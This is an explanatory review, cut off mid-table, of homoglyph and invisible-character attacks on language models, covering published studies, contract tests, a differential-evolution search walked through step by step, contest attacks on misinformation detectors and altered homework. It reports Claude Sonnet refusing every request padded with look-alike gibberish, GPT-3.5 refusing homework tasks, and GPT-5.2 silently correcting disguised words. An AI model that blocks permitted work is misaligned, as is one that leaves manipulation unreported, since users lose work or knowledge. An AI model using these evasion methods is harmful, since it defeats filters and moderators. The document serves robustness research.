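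These figures alone don't show that copying helps, because a problem the model can read easily is also one it can copy correctly. Zhuo and colleagues therefore told the model that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and asked it to remove them first. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% without reasoning and from 57.5% to 72.8% with it. One worked example of a clean-up raised accuracy without reasoning to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B had rarely tried to write a clean copy, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. A user could also have a separate language model clean the text beforehand.

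A student who knows about the invisible characters can therefore undo much of the teacher's work with one extra sentence. But with three insertions per character, the instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B without reasoning from 2.6% to only 3.1%, and the example raised it to 8.5%.

The model wrote whole words, with "the" as a single token, even when the example in the prompt spelt everything letter by letter. The researchers had expected it to copy one letter at a time, skipping the noise in between, but it had apparently recognised the words before it began to write. Some of the attention components in Qwen3-14B also attended mainly to the real characters rather than the noise. The more noisy text the model had read, the less its internal vectors resembled those for clean text, which would not happen if it were following a strict rule for skipping characters.

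### What carries over from insertions to homoglyphs

Zhuo and colleagues tested insertions, not homoglyphs, and list substitution as a topic for future study. An insertion leaves all the original letters in place, so a model can recover the text by ignoring the added characters. Ignoring a homoglyph would leave the word missing a letter, because the homoglyph replaces the original. However, even the lightest attack in the table adds one character for every character of the question, whereas a teacher who uses homoglyphs may swap only two or three characters in the whole text.

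The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about homoglyphs. Some of the other findings should still apply: broken tokens alone barely reduce a large model's performance, a warning can help, and a model that can answer a short disguised question may fail on a long one.

*Antares-Smaug* compares the two kinds of change more directly, because it tests both on the same fine-tuned model. The model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and 57% when a Cyrillic look-alike replaced every letter that has one. The gap was much wider when fewer characters were changed. Variation selectors after 30% of the characters eliminated 54% of the right answers, but Greek look-alikes at 30% eliminated only 11.8%, and Cyrillic look-alikes at 10% only 5.7%. One model's results can't settle the matter, but they suggest that light homoglyph substitution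 is a much weaker attack than invisible characters.

Unlike invisible characters, homoglyphs can be ambiguous, because several Cyrillic letters look like one Latin letter and sound like another. Cyrillic р, for example, looks like p but stands for the sound r. Models can read such letters by sound. In *CyrillicQA* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered 82.9% of 790 two-choice English questions transcribed phonetically into Cyrillic, where guessing would give about half. To read a Cyrillic р in an English word, a model must therefore determine whether it stands for p or r, usually with only the surrounding letters as evidence.

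### Early results on source code

The first GPT models that researchers tested on homoglyphs in program code did badly. In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) paired 300 short JavaScript programs with correct descriptions of what they do. Starting from the top of the code, they replaced characters with others that Unicode lists as intended to have the same shape. They then asked the model whether the code matched the description, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The right answer was always "yes". The percentages below are shares of the characters that have such a lookalike, not of all characters.

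| Share of replaceable characters swapped | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 60.7% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 67.7% | 64.3% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, probably wasn't the worst of them, though its results looked by far the worst. Wen and colleagues suspect that it detected the strange characters and answered "no" in response, perhaps because OpenAI had added a safeguard. The experiment can't confirm this, since a one-word answer contains no explanation. GPT-4o may also have evaluated the code exactly as written. A JavaScript keyword with a Cyrillic letter is no longer a keyword, so the altered program may not run, and "no" would then be a defensible answer.

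The test also had no programs with wrong descriptions. A model that answered "yes" more often on disguised code would therefore have looked robust, and one that answered "no" more often would have looked vulnerable, even if both interpreted the code equally well. The older models' scores of 60% to 70% may partly reflect a tendency toward one answer. All three models are now obsolete, and the study is mainly useful as a warning about how to score an attack.

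### Contracts with substituted letters

*The new DDoS* describes one developer's own tests from early 2026, which came closer to everyday use. The developer, paultendo, sent more than 130 requests to GPT-5.2, a faster version of it, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The requests used three invented documents: a software licence, a consulting contract and a set of instructions for a heart patient leaving hospital. For the contracts, the models had to summarise each clause, list the clauses that created financial risk and name the terms that created it. The worry was that a model might silently skip a clause it could not read.

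In the first test, the developer put Cyrillic letters and similar substitutes into important words such as "liability", making three substitutions in one version of the contract and twelve in another. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet found all 23 clauses in both. GPT-5.2 also named about 29 of the 30 risk terms each time. Sonnet named an average of 26.2 in the clean contract, 22.0 with three substitutions and 28.0 with twelve. Sonnet did better with twelve substitutions than with three, so the lower score probably reflects variation between runs, though it is hard to be sure with only five runs per version.

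In a harder test, the disguised words reversed the meaning of a clause. The contract stated that the consultant's liability "shall not be limited to the total fees paid". A model that skipped the disguised "not" would wrongly report a cap on liability. Over five runs, each model interpreted all 70 such words correctly. The surrounding words made "not" much easier to infer, because few other words fit between "shall" and "be limited". The hospital instructions contained 28 uses of "not", and both models read every one correctly in three runs.

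The developer then replaced 57.5% of the contract's lowercase letters, which removed much of the readable context around each word. Both models still reported the liability clause correctly in all three runs. Many of the substitutes were modified Latin letters, such as ŧ for t and ɦ for h. The developer measured them as nearly identical to the plain letters in Geneva, an Apple font, but in many other fonts the extra stroke or hook is visible. They may be easier for a model to interpret than Cyrillic letters, since writers of some languages use ŧ as a variety of t.

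The models made some errors, but not by misreading substituted words. Haiku found only 10 of the 23 clauses in the clean contract, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of homoglyphs. When the developer surrounded a clean contract with blocks of look-alike gibberish, Sonnet refused every request, while GPT-5.2 worked as before. Someone who can hide such gibberish in a document, for example in white text on a white page, could stop Sonnet from reviewing it.

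GPT-5.2 also corrected the disguised words without mentioning them. In the test with reversed meanings, its replies never mentioned anything odd, while Sonnet's did in four of five runs. When the developer asked directly whether someone had manipulated the text, both models found every kind of substitution. A lawyer who asks only for a summary may therefore get a correct one without learning that searching the document for "not" will miss the disguised copies.

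The bill rose even when the answers stayed correct.

| Contract | GPT-5.2 tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 881 | 975 |
| Words that reverse the meaning disguised | 961 (+9%) | 1,070 (+10%) |
| 57.5% of lowercase letters replaced | 4,567 (+418%) | 5,209 (+434%) |

The heavily substituted version cost more than five times as much to read, because most of the substitutes were rare letters that take several tokens each. paultendo calls this "Denial of Spend", since an attacker could raise a company's costs without making its service fail. This increase applies only to the text sent to the model. Replies cost extra and may not get longer, so the total bill would rise by less than fivefold.

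### The newest models tested

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models with published results for ordinary English documents disguised only with look-alike letters. Two studies from September 2026 tested newer models, but they used Chinese text or mixed several disguises.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, classify Chinese posts as hostile, abusive, harmless or unclear. One of its disguises replaces parts of a Chinese character with similar shapes from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") becomes カロ, two Japanese letters. Human readers identified every character disguised this way, even without context. The models still correctly classified 74.6% of the posts they had got right in their original form.

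Despite this loss, accuracy fell by only 5.6 percentage points, because the disguise also turned many wrong decisions into right ones. Some of these changes probably concern borderline posts, since even the human annotators often disagreed about the labels at first. The loss was larger when the disguise covered the words that decide the label than when it covered only the words around them. In the text tests on a smaller, balanced set of posts, a warning about deliberate disguises raised the share of right decisions kept only from 76.2% to 77.6%. Pictures of the same posts did slightly better, at 80.7%, presumably because an image shows the model the characters' shapes.

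*RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on restoring 3,600 disguised messages that direct readers to a website. The messages combined look-alikes with sound-alikes, Chinese characters split into parts, and irrelevant symbols. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 are the newest models in the test and the newest with any published result on this sort of disguised text. GPT-5.6 Sol got 1.1% of characters wrong, but it recovered the message, its purpose and the web address all correctly in only 73.3% of cases.

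The remaining errors do the most harm in web addresses, where one wrong letter leads to a different website or to none. A model can misread a letter in an ordinary sentence and still understand it. Kimi K3 and the older GPT-5.4 both got about 1.6% of characters wrong, but GPT-5.4 recovered 95.2% of the addresses and Kimi K3 only 84.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 recovered 72.2%. An invented address also gives a model little context for guessing a letter, much like a digit in a mathematics problem. Alexander and colleagues found that most popular chatbots recognise many homoglyphs and put the original character back, so a teacher who wants an altered question to work has to look for substitutes the chatbots don't recognise.

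## How the characters to replace are chosen

Anyone who wants to replace only a few letters has to decide which ones, and even a short text offers too many combinations to test them all. Suppose a paragraph contains 100 letters with three look-alikes each, and the attacker will swap exactly five. There are about 75 million ways to pick the five letters and 243 ways to replace them, which makes about 18 billion versions of the paragraph. Attackers therefore pick letters at random, follow a fixed rule, or use the model's outputs to find where it is vulnerable.

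### The problem in symbols

Boucher and colleagues describe the task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original text, f(x) the model's output and p a perturbation, so that p(x) is the altered text. The attacker sets a budget b and looks for a p that satisfies both of these conditions:

dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b

f(p(x)) ≠ f(x)

For homoglyphs, dist is the number of swapped characters. This version is called an untargeted attack because any change in the output counts as success. It is enough for a teacher who would accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular output t, so the second condition becomes f(p(x)) = t. A writer who wants the label "human" needs a targeted attack.

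An untargeted attack can succeed without helping the attacker. If a filter has wrongly passed a misleading article, a character swap that changes the verdict gets the article blocked. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the BODEGA test framework, therefore limits targeted attacks to misleading texts that the filter caught in their original form.

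The best method also depends on what the attacker can see. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate directly which parts of the text most affect the output. Boucher and colleagues assume that the attacker can only send in texts and read the outputs. BODEGA also gives the attacker the classifier's training data and its score, which shows how close the text came to the other label.

### Random swaps and fixed pairs

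Random replacement needs no access to the model, and it often works on simple classifiers. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, reports that when he made altered texts by hand, the first or second random attempt usually succeeded, especially against models with only a few possible outputs.

Swapping more letters helps only up to a point. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* replaced characters at set rates, without searching for the most effective ones. With about 45 swaps per sample, 40% of samples evaded a detector, and with about 89 swaps, 41% did. To get any of the remaining samples past the detector, an attacker would have to choose the letters differently.

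Another simple method is to use fixed pairs, for example replacing every Latin a with a Cyrillic а. The attacker can check once that the pair looks right and then reuse it everywhere. According to *Hijacking Text Heritage*, several pairs work better than one. Alexander and colleagues start from look-alikes that chatbots fail to recognise, choose a substitute, and then decide where to put it.

### Searching with differential evolution

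Boucher and colleagues use differential evolution, a method that improves a group of guesses over several rounds and needs only the model's outputs. In a simplified example that allows two swaps, every possible swap in a text is numbered in order, so swap 1 might replace the first o with a Cyrillic о. Each guess is a pair of these numbers, such as (3, 19).

1. **Candidates.** The program starts with 32 random pairs and scores each one.
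2. **Mutation.** To improve the candidate (3, 19), it picks three others at random, a, b and c, and calculates a + F × (b − c), where F is a constant between 0 and 2. If F is 0.5, a is (7, 31), b is (22, 12) and c is (12, 18), the result is (12, 28). (The formula printed in the paper subtracts b from itself, which would always give zero, so it must be a misprint.)
3. **Crossover.** The program mixes the old candidate with the new pair. It takes each number from the new pair with a set probability, and always takes at least one. Here it might take the 12 and keep the 19, which gives (12, 19).
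4. **Scoring.** It makes swaps 12 and 19 in the text and sends the result to the model. For a translation system, the score is the Levenshtein distance between the new translation and the original one, meaning the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For a classifier, the score can be how far the probability of the correct label has fallen.
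5. **Selection.** If (12, 19) scores at least as well as (3, 19), it takes its place. Otherwise the program keeps (3, 19).

Each round repeats steps 2 to 5 for all 32 candidates, and after at most ten rounds the program returns the text with the best score. As the candidates converge on the same weak spots, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps. This works best if neighbouring swaps have similar effects, which is plausible within a word but less so across a word boundary.

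With these settings, a search sends the model about 350 texts per input: 32 at the start and 32 in each round. Boucher and colleagues ran it with budgets from zero to five changes. On one set of machines, the search took an average of 432 seconds per sentence for translation, 51 seconds for judging whether two sentences agree, and 18 seconds for detecting toxic comments. A longer search could have found better swaps, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

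The search seems to find the words that matter without being given them in advance. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used it to hide evidence from a fact-checking system and observed that it often altered names and main verbs, the words that tie a piece of evidence to a claim. The method is also easy to reuse because TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, includes it with the same default settings of 32 candidates and ten rounds, and uses homoglyphs by default.

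### What the search did to the models of 2021

One of the paper's best-known examples needed no search. In 2021, Google Translate rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but when Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin a with a Cyrillic а, it gave "папа", the Russian for "father". The Cyrillic letter may have caused the system to treat the word as Russian and interpret the other letters by sound.

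The search found subtler failures. After it replaced one j, one i and one h with look-alikes, the sentence "I just can't believe where she was" still looked normal, but a Facebook model translated it into French as a statement about being unable to underestimate the place where a scribe was.

Boucher and colleagues took their homoglyphs from a short Unicode list of characters meant to have the same shape, rather than from the larger confusables list. They also tested three other kinds of change: invisible characters, reorderings (control characters that display text in a different order from how it is stored) and deletions (an extra letter followed by a backspace that hides it).

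Homoglyphs made every model perform worse, and the effect grew with the number of swaps. The paper plots each kind of change separately, but the percentages in its text are maxima across several kinds, so they give only an upper limit on the effect of homoglyphs.

| Task | Model | Largest stated effect of up to five changes | Kinds of change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM classifier | Performance fell by up to 75% | Homoglyphs, reorderings, deletions |
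| Inference: judging whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | Attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases | All four |
| Entity recognition: labelling names of people, places and so on | BERT | Attacker's chosen label in up to 90.2% of cases | Homoglyphs, reorderings, deletions |
| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT | Attacker's chosen label in up to 79.2% of cases | Homoglyphs, reorderings, deletions |

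Invisible characters had no effect on the toxicity, entity and emotion models, probably because their tokenisers discarded them. The paper gives the translation results only as curves. All four kinds of change made the French translations worse, and reorderings altered them the most.

The percentages for chosen labels depend on how success was counted in each test. In the inference test, the attacker tried to force each of three labels in turn. One of them was already correct, so about a third of the attempts would have counted as successes without any changes to the text. In the entity test, an attempt counted as a success if any one token in the output received the chosen label. This standard is generous because swaps break words into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to produce the label.

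Boucher and colleagues also compared their changes with older attacks that leave visible traces. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) describes one, TextBugger, which can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, use a similar-looking character or replace a word with one of similar meaning. With a budget of ten, the imperceptible changes fooled RoBERTa about as often as the visible ones did, so the search's main advantage was that readers wouldn't notice its changes.

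These results are now historical, because newer models have superseded all the ones in the table. The search method doesn't depend on those models, however, and can run against anything that returns an output. *Character-Level Robustness Should Be Revisited* presents Charmer, another character-level search that uses repeated queries, and reports that it succeeded against Llama 2 as well as BERT.

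### Ranking the words first: CheckThat! 2024

A search can save effort by finding the important words before it changes any letters. Several teams tried this in a 2024 contest to fool misinformation detectors, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six teams attacked three classifiers on five problems: propaganda, false claims about COVID-19, fact-checking, rumours and biased news. The classifiers were a BiLSTM (an older and smaller kind of neural network), BERT, and a version of RoBERTa that the organisers had trained to resist attacks that replace whole words. The organisers revealed the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline.

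Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, entered a homoglyph attack that works in two stages. The first stage hides one word at a time behind a placeholder and records how far the classifier's score for the original label drops:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score with that word hidden

The second stage starts with the most important word and creates up to 50 versions of it, each with different letters swapped at random. It tries the versions with the fewest swaps first and stops as soon as the label changes. If none changes the label, it keeps the most damaging version in the text and moves on to the next word. In rumour posts, the attack chose the word "breaking" against all three classifiers.

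The table shows the official results. "Score" is the BODEGA score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Problem (average words per text) | Labels changed, BiLSTM | Labels changed, BERT | Labels changed, RoBERTa | Score, BERT | Queries per text, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (21) | 57% | 47% | 40% | 0.33 | 438 |
| COVID-19 claims (27) | 78% | 82% | 76% | 0.45 | 142 |
| Fact-checking (38) | 66% | 73% | 68% | 0.55 | 710 |
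| Rumours (253) | 28% | 37% | 35% | 0.15 | 986 |
| Biased news (605) | 91% | 86% | 77% | 0.47 | 807 |

Roadhouse and colleagues suspect that longer texts are harder to attack because they need more changes. That fits the results for the rumours but not for the news articles, which were the longest texts, since the attack changed the labels of most of them. The attack also worked on RoBERTa, whose tokeniser builds its tokens from bytes, so it didn't rely on unknown tokens.

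Roadhouse and colleagues also tried swapping only letters near the start and end of each word the search had selected. On all five problems, this changed fewer of BERT's labels than swapping random letters did, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

The entry came fifth of six, with an average score of 0.38, while the winner scored 0.75. The only team below it, at 0.35, also used homoglyphs. This ranking says little about how well homoglyphs deceive people, because of how BODEGA calculates its score:

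score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The character measure treats a Cyrillic о as no closer to a Latin o than a z is. A language model estimates the similarity of meaning, and homoglyphs may confuse it just as they confuse the classifier. People judged 100 successful fact-checking attacks from each team and found that the two homoglyph entries preserved the meaning in 99% and 96% of cases, compared with 11% for the winner, which often replaced key words such as times and places. However, the judges saw the changes highlighted, so their ratings don't measure whether a reader would notice anything odd.

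Homoglyph results from three teams allow a rough comparison of search methods. Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues (2024), in *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024*, went through each text word by word, swapping one random letter at a time. If no single swap worked on a short text, they started again and let the changes accumulate. Demirok, Mergen and colleagues (2024), in *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*, used a genetic algorithm with 20 candidates and up to ten rounds. This relative of differential evolution joins the first part of one altered text to the last part of another. Their contest entry also split words with spaces, but they tested homoglyphs alone too. The figures below are simple averages over the five problems.

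| Method | Labels changed, BERT | Labels changed, RoBERTa | Queries per text, BERT | Queries per text, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking words (Roadhouse and colleagues) | 65% | 59% | 617 | 898 |
| Word by word (Valle-Aguilera and colleagues) | 46% | 30% | 192 | 161 |
| Genetic algorithm (Demirok and colleagues) | 73% | 55% | 230 | 342 |

The genetic algorithm did about as well as ranking and used well under half as many queries. This is surprising because the algorithm made little use of the classifier's answers. It gave every candidate that failed to change the label the same penalty, however close the candidate came, so until one succeeded the algorithm did little more than try random swaps. This agrees with Boucher's experience that random changes often fool a classifier.

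The comparison has two weaknesses. No team had a fixed limit on how much it could alter the text, so a method could gain an advantage by changing more letters. The word-by-word program also deleted single-character items such as quotation marks, and Valle-Aguilera and colleagues attribute many of its successes on short texts to missing punctuation rather than homoglyphs.

### What limits a search

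The first obstacle is the number of queries an attack needs. BODEGA records them but sets no maximum, and some entries in the contest used thousands per text. Social media companies don't publish their posting limits, but *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day. At that rate, the 617 queries that the ranking method needed against BERT would take six days to two months for a single text. Przybyła and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to the classifier as a first defence.

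Hiding a classifier's scores and showing only its labels may hinder differential evolution less than the ranking method. In the inference test by Boucher and colleagues, differential evolution forced the chosen label in up to 79.6% of cases using only labels, compared with 80.0% when it also used probabilities. The ranking method would rarely find which word matters from labels alone, because hiding one word seldom changes the label.

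An attacker can avoid query limits by running the search on a different model and hoping the result transfers to the target. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* points out that someone who knows a filter's training data could build a substitute and query it freely. Teachers depend on transfer too. Boucher and colleagues found that texts altered to fool Google Translate also worsened Microsoft's translations, and vice versa. But they tested only 20 sentences, with three rounds of search instead of ten to save money, and they mixed homoglyphs with the other kinds of change.

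The last limit on the number of swaps is how they look on the reader's screen. Boucher treats the number of imperceptible changes as effectively unlimited, since readers will not notice them however many there are. For homoglyphs, this holds only if every substitute looks right in the reader's font. If a reader had a 2% chance of noticing each swap, independently of the others, the chance of noticing none would be 90% with five swaps but only 36% with fifty.

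A search that optimises only the model's response makes this problem worse, because it will choose an odd-looking character whenever that character works best. Roadhouse and colleagues found that their short list of look-alikes had too little variety to be effective and switched to a software library with many more. Demirok and colleagues accepted only letters they considered indistinguishable by eye. Alexander and colleagues also had to reject candidates, since one look-alike for the digit 7 is visibly different from the real digit.

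An attacker who knows the reader's font can look for substitutes that suit it. Boucher and colleagues fed pictures of every character in one font to an image-recognition network and grouped the ones that looked alike. The groups were similar to Unicode's official lists. Przybyła and colleagues note that readers may ignore a message whose letters look strange, but none of the contest's scores measured appearance directly.

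## Programming assignments altered to make chatbots fail

A teacher who alters homework to make chatbots fail must still leave it solvable for students who do it themselves. Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, tried this with Python assignments from the University of Arizona. They altered the assignments in ten ways, two of which used look-alike characters, and then had students solve some of the altered assignments with ChatGPT. They found that the changes combined cut the average correctness of the solutions by 77%, while look-alike characters alone reduced it much less.

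### The assignments and the unaltered scores

The researchers took 58 assignments from the university's first two programming courses. They dropped four that involved graphical interfaces and split the rest into 84 short tasks, which require one function or class, and 22 long tasks, which usually require several functions or classes that work together. They scored each solution by the share of the instructors' test cases it passed.

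None of the five models fully solved any task from the first course. Salim and colleagues found this surprising, since earlier studies had reported good results on beginners' problems. They suggest that the models did poorly because the tasks were unusual and demanded exact output and file names, and because 60% of them gave some of the information in pictures. GPT-3.5 also refused seven tasks on grounds of academic integrity. The table gives the average scores for the second course.

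| Model | Short tasks (64) | Long tasks (12) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | 12.5% | 0% |
| Code Llama | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.6% | 8.3% |
| Mistral Large | 50.1% | 25.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 51.5% | 27.0% |

Copilot had an advantage, because it could produce up to ten solutions per task and the researchers kept the best one.

### Look-alikes compared with deletions, synonyms and rephrasing

Most of the changes targeted the five tokens that most affected the model's output. The researchers found these tokens with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output. They ran it on CodeRL, whose code they could inspect, and hoped that the other models would depend on the same words.

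They measured each change by its efficacy, the relative fall in the score:

efficacy = (score before − score after) ÷ score before

A fall from 70% to 40% therefore counts as a 43% drop, and a fall from 100% to 70% as a 30% drop. The measure requires a starting score above zero, so the tests covered only tasks that a model had at least partly solved. The table shows the share of those tasks on which each change lowered the score.

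| Change | CodeRL (16 tasks) | Code Llama (16) | Mistral (43) | GPT-3.5 (35) | Copilot (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes in five key tokens | 44% | 50% | 21% | 34% | 11% |
| Look-alikes throughout the text | 94% | 100% | 79% | 54% | 43% |
| One character deleted from each key token | 31% | 50% | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| Five key tokens deleted | 25% | 56% | 21% | 37% | 34% |
| A third of the sentences deleted | 94% | 69% | 91% | 89% | 80% |
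| Synonym for a key token, everywhere | 56% | 81% | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Synonym for a key token, in one place | 56% | 88% | 44% | 46% | 34% |
| Key sentence rephrased | 75% | 88% | 23% | 51% | 23% |
| Hyphens or underscores inserted in key tokens | 6% | 50% | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| File, function and class names replaced with random strings | 38% | 100% | 91% | 26% | 14% |

Look-alikes in five tokens affected fewer tasks than synonyms or rephrasing did on every model, and about as many as small deletions. When look-alikes were used throughout the text, they affected more tasks than synonyms or rephrasing on every model. Only deleting a third of the sentences did more damage to the three strongest models, but that isn't a fair comparison because it also removes information that an honest student needs.

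The comparison also favours the changes that came in many versions. The two look-alike methods each produced one version per task, or 75 in total, while the researchers made 2,052 versions with a synonym substituted throughout and 1,451 with sentences deleted. If a task counted as affected whenever any version lowered the score, synonyms had far more chances to succeed.

The paper also lists average efficacies, but they are hard to interpret. For Copilot, look-alikes throughout the text have an average efficacy of 47%, although they lowered the score on only 43% of the tasks. No efficacy can exceed 100%, so the average over the same set of tasks could be at most 43%, and the two figures must cover different sets.

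Many of the look-alikes also weren't homoglyphs in the strict sense. In the paper's example, à, ċ and ý replace a, c and y. A reader can see those accents, and à is common in the French and Italian text that models are trained on. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones.

Salim and colleagues also looked at why none of the changes worked on some tasks. In a sample of ten such tasks, the models wrote an average of 13.9 distinct solutions per task across all the altered versions, compared with 26.0 for ten tasks on which the changes worked well. The researchers conclude that a model is easier to disrupt when its answers vary a lot. But disrupting a model also produces new wrong answers, so the variety may be partly a result of the disruption rather than its cause.

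### What students did with the altered assignments

For the user study, the researchers recruited 30 undergraduates who had passed both courses, and paid them $20 each. Each student had a week to solve three assignments with ChatGPT, then sent in the chat histories and answered a survey. All but one used GPT-3.5, and the researchers discarded the data of the one who used GPT-4.

The researchers chose the study's six assignments from tasks on which at least one change had cut GPT-3.5's score by 80% or more, so the effects would probably be smaller on ordinary homework. In versions with deleted text, they replaced the text with an image of it. The page still looked normal, but a student who copied the text didn't get the image.

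On unaltered assignments, the students' solutions scored 71.3% on average. The table gives the relative fall from that level.

| Change | Attempts | Noticed | Fall, all attempts | Fall when noticed | Fall when not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes in key tokens | 13 | 9 | 18.1% | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| Look-alikes throughout | 16 | 14 | 31.3% | 35.7% | 0% |
| Characters deleted | 12 | 7 | 6.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
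| Tokens deleted | 7 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentences deleted | 10 | 6 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Sentence rephrased | 3 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Names replaced with random strings | 11 | 7 | 15.9% | 10.7% | 25.0% |

No row comes near the 77% figure, which Salim and colleagues got by averaging only the results of whichever change had worked best on each of the six assignments. To match it, a teacher would have to know in advance which change would work best on each assignment. Over all 72 attempts at altered assignments, the average fall was about 15%. Look-alikes were still the most effective change, at 31% when they covered the whole text and 18% when they covered a few words.

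Students noticed something unusual in 49 of the 72 attempts. The average fall was almost the same whether they noticed (15.0%) or not (15.4%), but the effect of noticing depended on how much of the text was altered. When look-alikes covered the whole text, nearly everyone noticed, but the solutions still suffered, presumably because repairing every word was too much work. When look-alikes covered only a few words, students who noticed lost little, while those who didn't lost 43.8%. This fits the idea that a light change works only if it goes unnoticed, but the 43.8% figure comes from just four attempts.

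In 32 of the 49 cases, students who noticed a change relied on ChatGPT to cope with it, and their solutions fell by an average of 9%. Others edited the assignment text before pasting it, and their solutions fell by 31%, probably because they edited the most heavily altered texts rather than because editing made things worse. Students who rewrote the wrong or missing parts of the code themselves saw no fall.

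Alexander and colleagues cite the study as a sign that students do the work themselves when a chatbot fails. Some did, but most left the problem to ChatGPT. The participants had also been told to use ChatGPT and already knew the material. Salim and colleagues argue that their estimate is cautious because experienced students should be better than beginners at spotting and undoing a change. They chose experienced students partly for ethical reasons, to avoid showing beginners how to get through the course with a chatbot.

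### What has changed since GPT-3.5

The five models are long obsolete. Salim and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on 1,113 altered prompts. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 281 and lower on 107. GPT-3.5 refused eight of the tasks, and GPT-4 refused none. Newer models do far better on unaltered beginners' problems. In *CodeEval* (2026), GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, scored 90.5% on 602 Python problems written for teaching. These problems differ from Arizona's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) also reports high scores across several earlier studies, but less consistent results on more complex tasks.

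Chatbots have also become better at reading altered text. The 2026 paper by Alexander and colleagues, who include Debray and Rahaman from the Arizona group, reports that simply swapping characters is no longer very effective. In *DoPE*, a paper on protecting whole exam documents, Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also write that small edits to the text are now largely ineffective, because either readers can see them or the model's software undoes them. This is their judgement of earlier work, not a measurement, but it agrees with paultendo's contract tests, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read nearly all the disguised words correctly.

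Homoglyphs might still cause trouble in programming assignments because these contain invented function names, file names and output formats, and the surrounding text gives few clues to their spelling. The tests on contracts and theory questions don't cover this. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) altered descriptions of programming tasks, but with typing errors, synonyms and translation into another language and back, not homoglyphs.

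### Do students copy and paste?

Salim and colleagues, like Alexander and colleagues, assumed that students would paste the assignment's text into a chatbot. A case from Alcorn State University in Mississippi suggests that many students do something close to this. Jason Gibson, a professor there, hid an instruction in a midterm that made chatbots include the word "Madagascar" in their answers. The trick exposed 32 of 35 students, according to the OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026).

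That is one class, and the hidden text would have reached the chatbot whether students uploaded the file or pasted the questions. Still, few of those students can have retyped the questions. Researchers who study how students use chatbots also look for pasted questions. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) counts pasting the question text as one way of asking for a full solution. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (2023) compared each query with every exercise in the course to measure how much of the query the student had copied.

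These students mostly had no reason to avoid pasting. A student who suspects a trick can undo it by retyping the question, or just the suspicious words. A screenshot takes even less effort and gives the model pixels instead of code points, so a Cyrillic а and a Latin a that look the same on the screen also look the same to the model.

Presenting programming problems as images once gave teachers some protection, because chatbots handled images badly, as the first-course tasks at Arizona suggest. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2024) describes how models that read both images and text undermine this tactic. Some current models also accept speech and live video, as *Exploring Student Choice and the Use of Multimodal Generative AI in Programming* (2025) notes, so a student could read the question aloud or point a phone at it.

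### Making screenshots harder to read

In *Legibility vs. Extractability*, Nguyen, Tran and Huynh of Auckland University of Technology tested ways to stop chatbots from reading screenshots. Some teaching platforms disable copying, and students get round this by photographing the screen. The researchers tried three custom fonts with increasingly distorted letters, some with strokes borrowed from Chinese and Japanese writing. They also tried slowly changing colours, coloured lines that move across the text, and a "cloud blur" that keeps the page out of focus except around the mouse pointer. The table gives the approximate share of characters each chatbot read correctly, and people's ratings from 1 (very difficult to read) to 5 (very easy).

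| Display | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Arial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
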